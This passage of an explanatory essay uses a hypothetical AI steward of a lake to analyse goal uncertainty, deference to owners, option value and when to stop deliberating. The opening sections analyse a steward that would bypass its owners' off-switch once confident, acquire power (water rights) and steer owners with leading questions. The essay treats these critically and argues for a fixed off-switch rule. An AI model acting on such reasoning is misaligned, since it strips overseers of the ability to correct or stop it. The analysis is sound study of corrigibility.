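At 0.99, the steward expects the owners' mistakes to do more harm than its own, so it prefers to bypass them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a designer has to balance two risks, since a robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain defers too much to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first communicates a preference. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but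 with a less rational human, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

However, uncertainty tends to run out. A steward that has read the owners' letters, asked them every useful question and watched their reactions may conclude that it can learn nothing more from them. The argument for deferring then no longer applies, even if the steward has settled on the wrong reading. AI alignment researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

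This can happen even if the steward remains uncertain. Suppose its credence is still 0.9, but the owners never thought about lineages and would now stop or allow the channel for unrelated reasons. The steward would learn nothing from their decision about which reading is right, so letting them stop it can only reduce the 5 it expects from acting. Uncertainty gives the steward a reason to defer only if it can learn from the owners' choice and can't get the same information another way.

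Deference also does little to discourage the steward from acquiring the water rights. They are worth +9.5 whether the goal meant the number of fish or both lineages, so the steward would learn nothing useful by asking the owners, and a mistake by them would only lose value. A steward could be very unsure about its goal and still be confident that more power would help.

The designer can change this by including a reading in which the owners want to control their own water. Suppose the steward gives this reading a credence of 0.1, and taking the rights is worth −40 if it is correct. Taking them without asking is then worth 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × 40 = 4.55, while asking reliable owners first is worth 8.55. The steward now has a reason to ask, but only because the designer thought to include the owners' control.

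### Whose options should the hedge protect?

AUP protects the agent's own options. That helps other people when damage affects everyone alike, but not when the steward can keep its own abilities while reducing theirs, as when it changes the locks. There is still a good case for restricting the steward by limiting its gains, but those gains don't measure what other people have lost.

The relevant losses are those of the owners, the villagers and anyone else who depends on the lake. Someone has to decide who belongs on that list and how much each person's options matter. The steward is a poor choice because it could then overrule a person by giving them less weight.

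A steward that defers protects the owners' ability to stop it. In the off-switch game, that ability depends on the steward's own estimate of whether the owners have anything to teach it, which may be wrong in exactly the cases where they most need the switch. It seems safer for the designer to make obeying the off-switch a fixed rule. By its own figures, the steward loses little by following this rule. If the owners are wrong 5% of the time, a steward with a credence of 0.99 expects to lose about 0.1, and one that is certain expects to lose 0.5.

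## Can evidence settle which interpretation is right?

The earlier case for waiting assumed that the steward would find out for certain what the owners meant. Evidence is seldom that good. The steward might find an old letter that mentions the basins, or ask the owners and get a hurried answer. Suppose that by next period it can get a verdict that is right 80% of the time, whichever reading is correct. Combining this with the steward's credences gives the probability of each case:

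| | Goal meant the number of fish | Goal meant both lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: number of fish | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Verdict: both lineages | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

After a verdict for the number of fish, the steward opens the channel, which contributes 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 6.4 to the expected value. After a verdict for both lineages, opening would contribute 0.18 × 10 − 0.08 × 40 = −1.4, so the steward leaves the channel shut and gets 0. The 6.4 comes a period late, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 6.4 = 5.76. Opening now is worth 5, so the steward should wait. (Even after a verdict for both lineages, the fish-count reading is still more than twice as likely. The steward holds back because of the size of the possible loss.)

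If the verdict is right only 70% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 40) = 4.59, and the steward should open the channel now. If the verdict is right with probability q, waiting is worth 0.9 × (13q − 4), which equals the value of opening now, 5, when q is about 73.5%. Below about 69%, the steward would open the channel whatever the verdict, so waiting is worth only 4.5. Between 69% and 73.5%, the verdict could change the steward's decision, but the expected benefit is smaller than the loss from delay.

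The kind of mistake the evidence produces also matters. Suppose one source never misses the lineage reading but raises a false alarm half the time when the owners only wanted more fish. The steward would open the channel even after an alarm, because most alarms would be false, so choosing this source is less cautious than it sounds. If a source instead never raises a false alarm but misses the lineage reading half the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × (9 − 2) = 6.3.

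### Three places to look

Some evidence is about the world, such as a survey of whether the lineages would interbreed if the basins were joined. If they wouldn't, opening the channel would do no harm under either interpretation, and the steward wouldn't need to know what the owners meant. But with the figures used here, the survey isn't worth waiting for, because the steward would open the channel whatever it showed. Opening is worth 5 if the lineages would merge and 9 if they wouldn't. If losing the lineages counted for 100 instead of 40, the survey could change the decision, because opening would be worth −1 if the lineages would merge.

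Other evidence is about the owners. The old letter may show what they had in mind when they wrote the instruction, while a conversation shows what they would say today. These can differ, since they wrote the instruction before anyone knew about the lineages. Their answer may also depend on how the steward asks. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites survey research in which people judged their own values differently when the questions came in a different order.

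In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent that assigns a small probability to people truly wanting whatever it has pushed them into wanting. Such an agent may expect to do better by pushing people towards something very easy to provide, if it can. A steward that asked the owners leading questions would get a clear answer, but the answer would reflect the questions rather than what the owners want. The calculation above assumes that the steward doesn't influence the verdict.

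The steward can also learn without observing anything new, by thinking through what follows from facts it already knows. For example, it might ask whether the owners would be satisfied if it replaced every fish in the lake with an equal number of hatchery trout. If they obviously wouldn't be, the instruction wasn't only about the number of fish, and the steward should raise its credence in the lineage reading.

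### What an argument is worth

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that the usual way of calculating the value of evidence also applies to this last kind. They call something *moral information* if acquiring it should change how confident a person is in some fundamental moral claim. Arguments, intuitions and experiences can all count.

In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. A malaria charity would provide 100,000 extra years of healthy human life, at $100 each. A campaign against cages would let 380 million hens live cage-free for about a year each. She is 99% sure that this improvement in the hens' lives has no moral value, and has 1% credence that it is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life per hen, which would make the campaign worth 3.8 million years. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 years,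 less than the malaria charity's 100,000, so on her present beliefs she should fund the charity.

If she could learn the truth about hens before choosing, there is a 1% chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million years. That chance is worth 37,000 years on average, so she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer. MacAskill and colleagues then suppose that she can only read the philosophical literature, which may be wrong:

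| How often the literature is right | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|
| Always | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $298,860 |
| 70% | Nothing |

Because she starts with a credence of only 1%, most verdicts in favour of the hens would be false alarms, even at 90%. Such a verdict would raise her credence to only 8.3%, but that would change her decision, since the campaign would then have an expected value of about 317,000 years. At 70%, no verdict would change her decision.

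These values depend on the scale that connects the two views. In another example from the book, Sophie, a student, could save a hundred lives abroad as an aid worker, or become a lawyer and help 22 relatives, giving each 0.3 times the benefit of having their life saved. She is 95% confident that helping a relative matters a hundred times as much as giving the same help to a stranger, and gives a 5% chance to the view that they matter equally. If helping a relative has the same value on both views, as MacAskill and colleagues assume, she should be willing to spend a little over 16 years of a 40-year career finding out which view is right.

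Suppose we instead hold the value of helping a stranger constant. The impartial view then implies that relatives matter less than she thought, rather than that strangers matter more. Her possible gain from switching careers is a hundred times smaller, and finding the answer is worth less than four months of her career. Elsewhere in the book, MacAskill and colleagues accept that both ways of connecting moral views can be legitimate. So before an agent can work out how long to investigate its values, it needs something very like the common scale that the lake's owners never supplied.

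The steward also needs to know how reliable its reasoning is. A weather forecaster can count how often it rained after a forecast of rain, but no later event will show the steward what the owners meant. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often, and by how much, past reflection has changed one's mind. They credit Christian Tarsney with the objection that such changes may be a sign of overconfidence rather than learning. They reply that overconfidence and self-interest also stop people from changing their minds when they should. That is true, but it makes the track record less informative, because a person's views may change too much or too little. For example, a steward that reverses its interpretation every evening changes its mind often but probably isn't getting closer to the truth.

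### When behaviour fits every reading

Watching the owners, even for a long time, may not free the steward from relying on arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an agent that already knows what a person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to observe. The agent tries to divide that behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward function fits the behaviour if paired with a suitable planner.

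Suppose the owners have kept the bank between the basins in good repair for thirty years. There are many explanations:

- They want both lineages to persist and are good at getting what they want.
- They want as many fish as possible and haven't realised that a channel would help.
- They want the lineages to merge and always do the opposite of what would achieve their goals.
- They don't want anything, and repairing banks is just what they do.

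The last two explanations are absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The fourth explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The third is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the goal and the planner. A realistic account is longer than the fourth because it has to describe human irrationality in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They concede that their case for this last claim is mostly qualitative.

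They also draw on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that limits what any hedge can do. If every reward function is possible, then whatever an agent does, its shortfall from the best result under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible shortfall. Caution doesn't help, because leaving the channel shut would be terrible for owners who desperately wanted hybrids. An agent therefore can't protect every goal that fits someone's behaviour, so it has to rule some out.

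Armstrong and Mindermann think it should do so with *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They note that people often agree about each other's motives, so people must already share such assumptions. The steward made some when it narrowed the possible meanings of its instruction to two. The theorem shows that the steward couldn't have found those two readings from behaviour alone, but it leaves open whether evidence can help the steward choose between them once it has them.

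Looking inside a person's head, or an agent's program, might provide further evidence. In another appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat it, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and call because she thinks, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him and call because she thinks, based on his confidence, that he will win, and she wants him to. Her action is the same in both cases, but the algorithm that produces it differs. The first algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

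This would settle the matter only if an observer could tell which part of the algorithm represents the cards and which represents Bob. A steward that has just changed its world model faces a similar difficulty. It may find "keep the fish thriving" in its memory and still not know what "fish" refers to in the new model.

### When the ambiguity doesn't matter

An agent doesn't always need to identify the goal exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what an agent could learn about a reward function from unlimited data if it already knew how the person turns wants into actions. Even then, several reward functions usually fit the data, so the researchers call the reward *partially identifiable*. They consider the remaining ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits leads to the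 same result in the task at hand. If both readings of the owners' instruction favour feeding the fish, the steward can feed them without knowing which reading is right.

Their results are fairly encouraging for an agent that will act in the same environment where it learned, because most kinds of data leave only ambiguity that doesn't affect the best policy. One exception is a list of which outcomes a person prefers, with no indication of how strongly. The steward could learn from such a list that the owners would rather lose some fish than lose a lineage, but not whether the loss is 5 or 40.

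A person who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about their values than someone who never does. On a standard model of human error, people choose the worse option less often when the difference in value is larger. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time, then under this model the gap in value between A and C is about twice the gap between A and B. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact pattern of errors and on having unlimited data.

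The encouraging results can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the owners use a fish feed that leads to a good spawning year half the time and a poor one otherwise. An observer works out that the feed is worth 2 to them on average. They might value a good year at 4 and a poor one at 0, or the reverse, because the average is 2 in both cases. As long as the odds stay even, the observer doesn't need to know which. But if a new feed makes good years certain, it is worth 4 under the first interpretation and 0 under the second, and the owners' past behaviour doesn't show which is right.

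Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the effects of an action change, many kinds of data put no limit on its new expected reward. The result holds when rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, but not for simpler kinds of reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops the framework further, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends it to people who don't discount the future at a constant rate.

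The lake has a similar problem for a simpler reason. While the basins were separate, owners who wanted many fish and owners who wanted two lineages would have done much the same things, so thirty years of records may not show which kind of owner the steward serves. The decision about the channel is the first on which they would disagree, and the one for which the steward needs the answer.

Skalse and colleagues show that combining sources helps if each rules out possibilities the other doesn't, and suggest using data from several environments. The steward could look for another case in which the owners had to choose between numbers and variety. If they once refused to replace two old breeds of sheep with a more productive cross, the steward would learn more from that than from another decade of lake records.

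### Readings nobody has thought of

All of this evidence helps an agent choose from a list of readings. The right reading may not be on the list, and then it isn't obvious how the agent could assign a value to keeping that reading available.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later, without assuming a list of what they might later want. An example is someone who chooses a restaurant months before the meal. If they knew what they would want on the night, they would value a menu only for its best dish. If they aren't sure, they may value a menu with both fish and steak more than a menu with only fish or only steak.

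The steward's options for next period have this pattern. If it can only leave the channel shut, they are worth 0. If it can only open the channel, they are worth 5. If it will know the right reading and can choose, they are worth 9. (These figures leave out the discount for waiting.)

Kreps proved that if someone's preferences between menus meet a few mild conditions, they choose as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu x by

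V(x) = Σ max U(b, s)

where U(b, s) is the value of option b under taste s, the maximum is over the options on the menu, and the sum is over all the tastes. The tastes come out of the theorem, so nobody has to supply them. Kreps later suggested using the same model for people who know that something relevant may happen but can't say what.

The list isn't unique, though. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Two lists with no tastes in common explain this person's choices equally well, so nobody could tell from them which tastes the person was providing for. Dekel and colleagues solved this by letting menus include lotteries, such as an even chance of fish or steak. If each possible taste ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the list is essentially unique.

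Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether the person actually foresees these tastes. Someone may think about every way the evening could turn out, or may just like having a choice and behave as if they had thought it through. So an agent can value flexibility consistently without listing the tastes it might have. But the theorem assumes someone already has preferences between menus, so a steward can't use it to decide how much flexibility to want or how many fish to give up for it.

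The model also requires someone to write a list of options instead of a list of tastes. A steward with the one-fish model would list the same options before and after opening the channel, so it would see no loss of flexibility.

An agent can make a rough allowance for readings it hasn't thought of. Suppose the steward gives a 5% chance to some unknown reading on which opening the channel is equally likely to be worth +20 or −20. These average to zero, so the unknown reading adds nothing to the value of opening now. But if the steward will discover the reading by next period, waiting allows it to open the channel only in the good case, which adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.45 to the value of waiting. Flexibility therefore has some value even if opening the channel is as likely to be bad as good on unknown readings. The 5% and the 20 are guesses, however, and the allowance is worth nothing if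 the steward never discovers what it missed.

*Preference for flexibility and random choice* (2013) compares the tastes a person provides for in advance with those that appear when the person chooses. The comparison can show when someone completely overlooked a taste. For the steward, this check would come too late to recover options it had already lost, but if it often finds itself wanting options it threw away, it should raise the 5%.

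Having more options isn't always better, even when keeping them requires no sacrifice. Dekel and colleagues allow for people who prefer a shorter menu because they expect to be tempted. Similarly, if the owners suspect that a neighbour will talk the steward into digging next year, they may prefer to take its digger away now.

### If there is no right answer

The owners' instruction may not determine what to do about the lineages. They used the word "fish" when they had no need to distinguish one kind from two, and perhaps no fact about them, then or now, makes one extension of the word correct. A stronger view, with roots in Wittgenstein and Quine, is that people can't make meaningful judgements about situations too unlike the ones they know. A milder version is that such judgements are meaningful but depend on details of how people reach them, and that no rule of good reasoning settles those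 details.

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes a hypothetical test of whether a person's values have a single right interpretation. The person could think for as long as they liked in comfortable surroundings, with a superintelligent AI to advise them and simulated copies of themselves to experiment on. The copies could hear the same arguments in a different order, or grow up in different circumstances. If they all arrived at the same values, it would make sense to say that the person had discovered what they value. If the copies confidently arrived at very different values, the person's values would be *under-defined*, meaning that there is no uniquely correct way to identify them, even given all the facts about the person.

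The essay holds that reflection involves both discovery and choice. Someone who believes in objective moral truths would expect good reflection to lead everyone to the same conclusions, and would blame any differences on errors. The essay argues against that belief, but the steward doesn't need to settle the dispute. It has to work out what a few people wanted done with a lake, and their wishes could be vague whether or not morality is objective.

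Vagueness about one question also needn't make the others vague. Draining the lake, for example, would be wrong on any version of the instruction. The steward doesn't have to be sure that the question has an answer before investigating it. Suppose an investigation would reveal either the correct reading or that there isn't one, and that if there isn't one, the steward would keep its present weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and open the channel. It should then investigate if the chance that a correct reading exists is more than about 14%, the same threshold as for an answer that might not arrive.

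Even if there is definitely no answer to discover, waiting can still be worthwhile because the owners can make a decision later. If there is a 90% chance that they will choose more fish next period and a 10% chance that they will choose both lineages, and their choice is what counts, then waiting is worth 8.1, just as before. The calculation requires only that the matter be settled later, whether by discovery or by decision. Similarly, the longer menu can be worth having even if Kreps's diner has no hidden preference for steak today.

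While it waits, the steward should search the records and test its arguments if there is a fact to find. If the owners have to choose instead, it should explain the consequences and try not to push them either way, because there is no correct answer that could later show it had influenced them badly.

Avoiding irreversible actions keeps most of its value for the same reason. If the lineages merge before the owners decide, the owners can no longer choose to keep both. They might also change their minds after deciding.

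Protecting each reading is harder to justify if the owners are dead and nobody else has the authority to decide, because neither reading is then wrong and the steward can't choose the wrong one. If 0.9 and 0.1 are treated as weights instead of probabilities, opening the channel comes out best, at +5, and waiting would only reduce this to 4.5. The steward could still compromise sensibly by doing something that works reasonably well on both readings, such as adding spawning beds to each basin, but the reason would be fairness to the two readings and no longer protection against a mistake.

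## When should an agent stop deliberating and commit?

*Optimal stopping* is the branch of mathematics that studies when to stop watching a process and act. At each step, one can take what is on offer or keep watching and lose something by waiting. A *stopping rule* specifies when to stop. For the steward, the process is its own inquiry into what the owners meant, and stopping means opening the channel, which it can do only once.

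Suppose a conclusive answer arrives by next period with probability p, and the steward will open the channel then if it has heard nothing. As before, the decision is worth 9 with an answer and 5 without one, and either way the value comes a period late:

waiting = 0.9 × (9p + 5(1 − p)) = 4.5 + 3.6p

Opening now is worth 5, so waiting is better when 3.6p is more than 0.5. This is true when p is above 5/36, the earlier threshold of about 14%.

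If p never changes, the steward is in the same position after a silent period as before it, so once it has chosen to wait, it should keep waiting until the answer comes. With a 30% chance of an answer each period, the wait lasts a little over three periods on average, and waiting is worth 6.57. With a 10% chance, the steward should open the channel immediately.

### What silence shows

After enough silent periods, the steward should start to doubt that the question has an answer it can find. The letter that would settle it may have burned, or the owners may never have had a view.

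Suppose the steward starts with a 50% chance that the question can be answered and, if it can, a 30% chance of getting the answer in each period. The chance of getting the answer in the first period is then 15%, just above the threshold. Waiting once is worth 5.04, so the steward should wait.

Of 100 stewards in this position, 50 have a question whose answer they can't find. Of the other 50, 15 get the answer in the first period and 35 don't. That leaves 85 stewards without an answer, and only 35 of them, or 41%, have a question that can be answered. A steward with no answer after the first period therefore has a 0.41 × 0.3, or about 12%, chance of getting one in the next, which is below the threshold. The steward should wait one period and then open the channel.

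A steward that started out 90% sure the question could be answered should wait longer, through seven silent periods, before opening.

### Why one step is sometimes enough

These calculations compare opening now with opening one period later, and ignore longer waits. That is safe in this example. If waiting one period beats opening now, the best plan must involve some waiting. If it doesn't, waiting longer can't help either, because silence can only lower the chance of an answer. Once that chance drops below 14%, it stays there, and each extra period of waiting would lose value.

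Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove both halves of this argument for an agent that loses a fixed amount of utility with each computation it performs before acting. They also warn that an agent looking only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one.

The steward would make this mistake if the owners' letter were in a language it couldn't read. Suppose it needs one period to find a translator and a second to get the translation, which is certain to settle the question. Waiting one period teaches the steward nothing and is worth 4.5, so a steward that looks only one step ahead opens the channel. Waiting two periods is worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. If an answer is sure to come, the steward should be willing to wait up to five periods for it.

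Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the value lost to each computation. If each period of delay lost the steward a flat 0.5, perfect information would be worth 9 − 5 = 4, and the best policy would wait at most eight periods on average.

A single inquiry can run much longer than average. In one example, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. It can simulate the second option as often as it likes, but each simulation slightly reduces its utility. A success and a failure cancel out and return the agent to its earlier beliefs, and this can happen any number of times. So the agent may lose more utility by deliberating than it could ever have gained from the decision, and still be right to continue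 at every step, because it can't recover what it has already lost. It does stop eventually, with probability one.

The result is different if the second option's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with every rate equally likely. Each new simulation then tends to move the estimate less than the one before. If each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by c, an agent following the best policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c is 0.01.

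### How waiting becomes endless

A steward could easily forget to learn from silence and keep using its original estimate of 15%. Each period it would calculate that waiting is worth 5.04 and opening is worth 5, so it would wait. If the question has no answer, it would wait forever. Averaged over both possibilities, this policy is worth 3.28, much less than opening the channel on the first day.

An agent can also wait forever without making any error about the facts. Suppose delay does no harm, and each period of study lets the steward design a slightly better channel, so that opening after n periods is worth 10 − 5/(n + 1). The values are 5, 7.5, 8.33, 8.75 and so on. Opening one period later is always better, so a steward that follows this comparison never opens the channel and gets 0. There is no best time to open, but almost any deadline would do well, and opening after 99 periods, for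 example, is worth 9.95.

Discounting usually solves this problem. If each period of delay again multiplies value by 0.9, the steward gets the most value, 6.75, by opening after one or two periods. But if the value of opening grew by more than about 11% per period forever, the growth would more than offset the discount, and the steward would again always do better by waiting.

In a third version, the agent trusts its later self. It wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't mind when. If it can prove that its later self will make sure the button gets pressed, it has no need to press it now. Its later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

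*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about this kind of trust. It concerns an endless series of mathematical theories that include ordinary arithmetic, in which each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true. An agent might want such a series so that it could rely on the proofs of each later self. The theorem shows that anything that fits these theories must contain extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary counting numbers. A proof that the agent presses the button "at some step" may therefore be about a step that never comes.

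The steward can avoid the practical form of this trap by predicting what it will actually do next period. If it will reason the same way then, and that reasoning favours delay, it can't value waiting on the assumption that it will open the channel next period.

### Deliberating about deliberation

Working out whether to keep thinking also takes time. The steward could first ask whether that calculation is worthwhile, but answering that question takes time too, and so on without end.

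In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the final decision, if the agent continues optimally afterwards, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. The agent should act when no computation has a positive value.

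This definition doesn't end the regress, because an agent would have to plan all its future thinking to apply it exactly. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that Russell and Wefald recognised this as intractable. It adds that doing a little reasoning about what to compute can still be better than doing none or trying to do it perfectly. Hay and colleagues give some evidence for this. They used approximate rules to decide which moves to simulate in Go, and these did better than rules designed for slot-machine problems, in which every trial costs money. The slot-machine rules also gave no way to decide when to stop, since they were meant for endless trials.

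In practice, then, the regress ends with a cheap rule that the agent follows without first working out whether to follow it. This is less arbitrary than it sounds. In the even-odds example, a steward that stops at exactly the right time gets 5.04 instead of 5. If the calculation costs more than 0.04, the steward should skip it and open the channel. When an answer is certain to arrive next period, waiting gains 3.1, and a very rough estimate is enough to see that. Rough estimates mostly go wrong when the choices are nearly equal, and then the mistake costs little. (A wrong guess about the stipulated loss of 40 could cost a great deal, but more calculation wouldn't correct it.)

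Inquiry can also require actions that do harm. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's approach to agents that operate software through its screens, and points out that such an agent may have to act in the software to get an observation. Likewise, the steward may have to net fish from a small population to learn more about the lineages, and should count any harm from the netting as a reason against further inquiry.

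### Rules simple enough to follow

A deadline is the simplest protection against endless waiting. In the examples above, the right deadline is one silent period for a steward with even odds and seven for one that starts out 90% sure. It's better if the owners set the deadline, because one that the steward can extend hardly limits how long it waits. Heath and Anderson (2009) argue in *Procrastination and the Extended Will* that people, too, keep their own procrastination in check largely with the help of social scaffolding.

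The owners should also say what happens when time runs out. The steward should open the channel if the loss is 40, but leave it shut if the loss is above 90. A fixed deadline doesn't allow for new information. It would be foolish to stop deliberating the day before a translator finishes the letter, so the owners might allow an extension for a named event with a date.

Another rule is to act only above a certain level of confidence, and to demand more confidence the more there is to lose for good. For the lake, the steward can calculate how confident it has to be in the fish-count reading before it opens the channel:

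| Permanent loss if the reading is wrong | No prospect of an answer | 30% chance each period | Certain answer next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 65% | 83% |
| 40 | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 400 | 98% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The confidence required to commit depends on how likely an answer is, as well as on the loss. If a designer fixed the threshold at 94% and the question had no answer, the steward would never open the channel, because its confidence would stay at 90%. The threshold should fall as an answer becomes less likely. In the even-odds example, it falls from 90.4% to 89.4% after one period without an answer, and the steward's 90% is then enough.

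The steward could also commit in stages. Suppose it can spend 1 and one period establishing a small population of each lineage in nearby ponds, which would reduce the loss from a merger in the lake from 40 to 5. Opening the channel afterwards would be worth 0.9 × (9 − 0.5) − 1 = 6.65, compared with 5.04 from waiting for an answer that may not exist, and it doesn't depend on anyone finding out what the owners meant. Committing in stages looks like the best of these rules when a suitable first stage is available, but that stage must not itself risk the harm. Digging a narrow channel first would not work, because even a few fish crossing each year could eventually merge the lineages.

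### Asking someone else

The steward can ask the owners to decide. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that developers currently discourage software agents from asking. Most benchmarks score only completed tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who found that graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks the user's credit card.

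They propose *informed abstention*, a pause that blocks the agent's next action, names what is missing and leads to a definite next step:

- If a required detail is missing, the agent asks for it. A user who says "give Sarah a bonus" may not have said which Sarah, or how much.
- If the agent can't confirm something it is relying on, it makes one limited check, then either continues or hands the task to a person.
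- If the action would create a serious commitment that nobody has approved, the agent explains the consequences and asks for approval.

In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced these pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability was 75% to 92% in scenarios where the agent had the authority to act, so the software also prevented some useful work.

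Limiting the agent to one check sensibly prevents endless verification. But the agent pauses only when an operation's requirements call for it, not whenever it has general doubts. "Open the channel" has no missing details, so the ambiguity in "fish" wouldn't trigger a question. The steward would stop only if someone had listed digging as an action that needs approval. The steward would still need a deadline in case the owners never reply.

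### The long reflection

Some philosophers think humanity as a whole should wait before making irreversible choices. The best-known statement of this proposal is Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in a critical 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. Ord describes three phases. Humanity first makes the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes low, and keeps it low. It then takes time to work out what it wants, which he calls the *long reflection*, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. Ord's threshold for taking each bold and possibly irreversible step, such as redesigning human biology, is that people are "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of what they are aiming at.

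*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects William MacAskill's descriptions of the long reflection from interviews. In one, he imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what matters. In another, he suggested perhaps a million years. He wanted to lock in as little as possible and to leave even the method of moral reasoning open. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgements, or hand them over only gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

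The proposed periods of reflection are less excessive than they seem if humanity could last for a billion years. Suppose the only loss from delay is the time it takes, so that a century of reflection loses one ten-millionth of the future's value. With the steward's other figures unchanged, another century would be worthwhile if it had even a one-in-eight-million chance of settling the question.

The same calculation makes it hard to see when the reflection would end. Stocker asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* why people who could do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Hanson feared that they wouldn't be able to stop, because many people would see a static world as ideal after centuries of living in it, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever.

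Hanson's main objection is to the global control that waiting would require. Ordinary choices about work, family and technology add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger control than preventing a few specific catastrophes, and he thought this control would deserve the name "world government". A defender of waiting could allow changes that are hard to reverse and block only the permanent ones. But someone would then have to decide how hard is too hard, and that decision would also shape the future.

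Stocker adds that humanity might have to make irreversible choices before it can reflect on them. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, and making philosophers wiser might require enhancing their brains, but these are the kinds of change the reflection is supposed to examine. He considers the reply that powerful computers could complete the reflection in days, but points out that people could make irreversible mistakes while building them. He also doubts that there is a single answer, since some good values may conflict permanently.

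Lukas Gloor, whose argument MichaelA also quotes, questions how much suffering waiting would prevent. He argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in charge of the future, they will probably avoid most of the worst outcomes anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from cases that pass a point of no return before such people can decide anything. On this view, for someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering, keeping humanity's options open is worth much less than it seems.

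These objections are strong against a worldwide halt lasting thousands of years but weaker against postponing a few specific decisions. Hanson himself conceded that slowing change in limited areas for limited times might be possible.

MacAskill's recent statements are broader. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, introduces *viatopia*, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is now only one proposal for what viatopia might look like. His provisional list of its features includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. These two features are in tension, because stable arrangements are hard to undo. In an interview summarised in Wiblin's *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more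 than you think* (2026), he compares the aim to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of making decisions that left room for experiment. Locking in a procedure is much less restrictive than freezing the world, though the choice of procedure can still favour some outcomes.

AI might shorten the reflection, since it could do much of the research quickly. Stefan Torges disputes this in *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, 2026), arguing that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". In a footnote, he imagines a person asking an AI to predict what they will eventually choose. If only one prediction would still come true after the person heard it, hearing it either makes no difference or causes the choice by itself. If the person would defy any prediction, the AI can't tell them a true one. If several predictions would each come true once spoken, the AI makes the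 choice by picking one. The person could tell it how to pick, but they would then be choosing for themselves again and would have to decide whether to reflect first.

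## What is lost while an agent waits and others act?

A steward that waits can lose value in three ways. The benefit of acting comes later, the opportunity to act may expire, and someone else may make the choice first. The lake calculations have mostly included only the first loss. Extra fish that arrive one period late have an expected value today of 8.1 instead of 9.

MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, warns that people who say "we can still do it later" often overlook what is lost in the meantime. If researchers are trained a year later, they have one year less to work on the problem before it is too late to help. A delayed campaign may miss the one moment when legislators are considering the subject. MichaelA adds that delay can be worthwhile even if the agent learns nothing by waiting, provided the action will become more beneficial.

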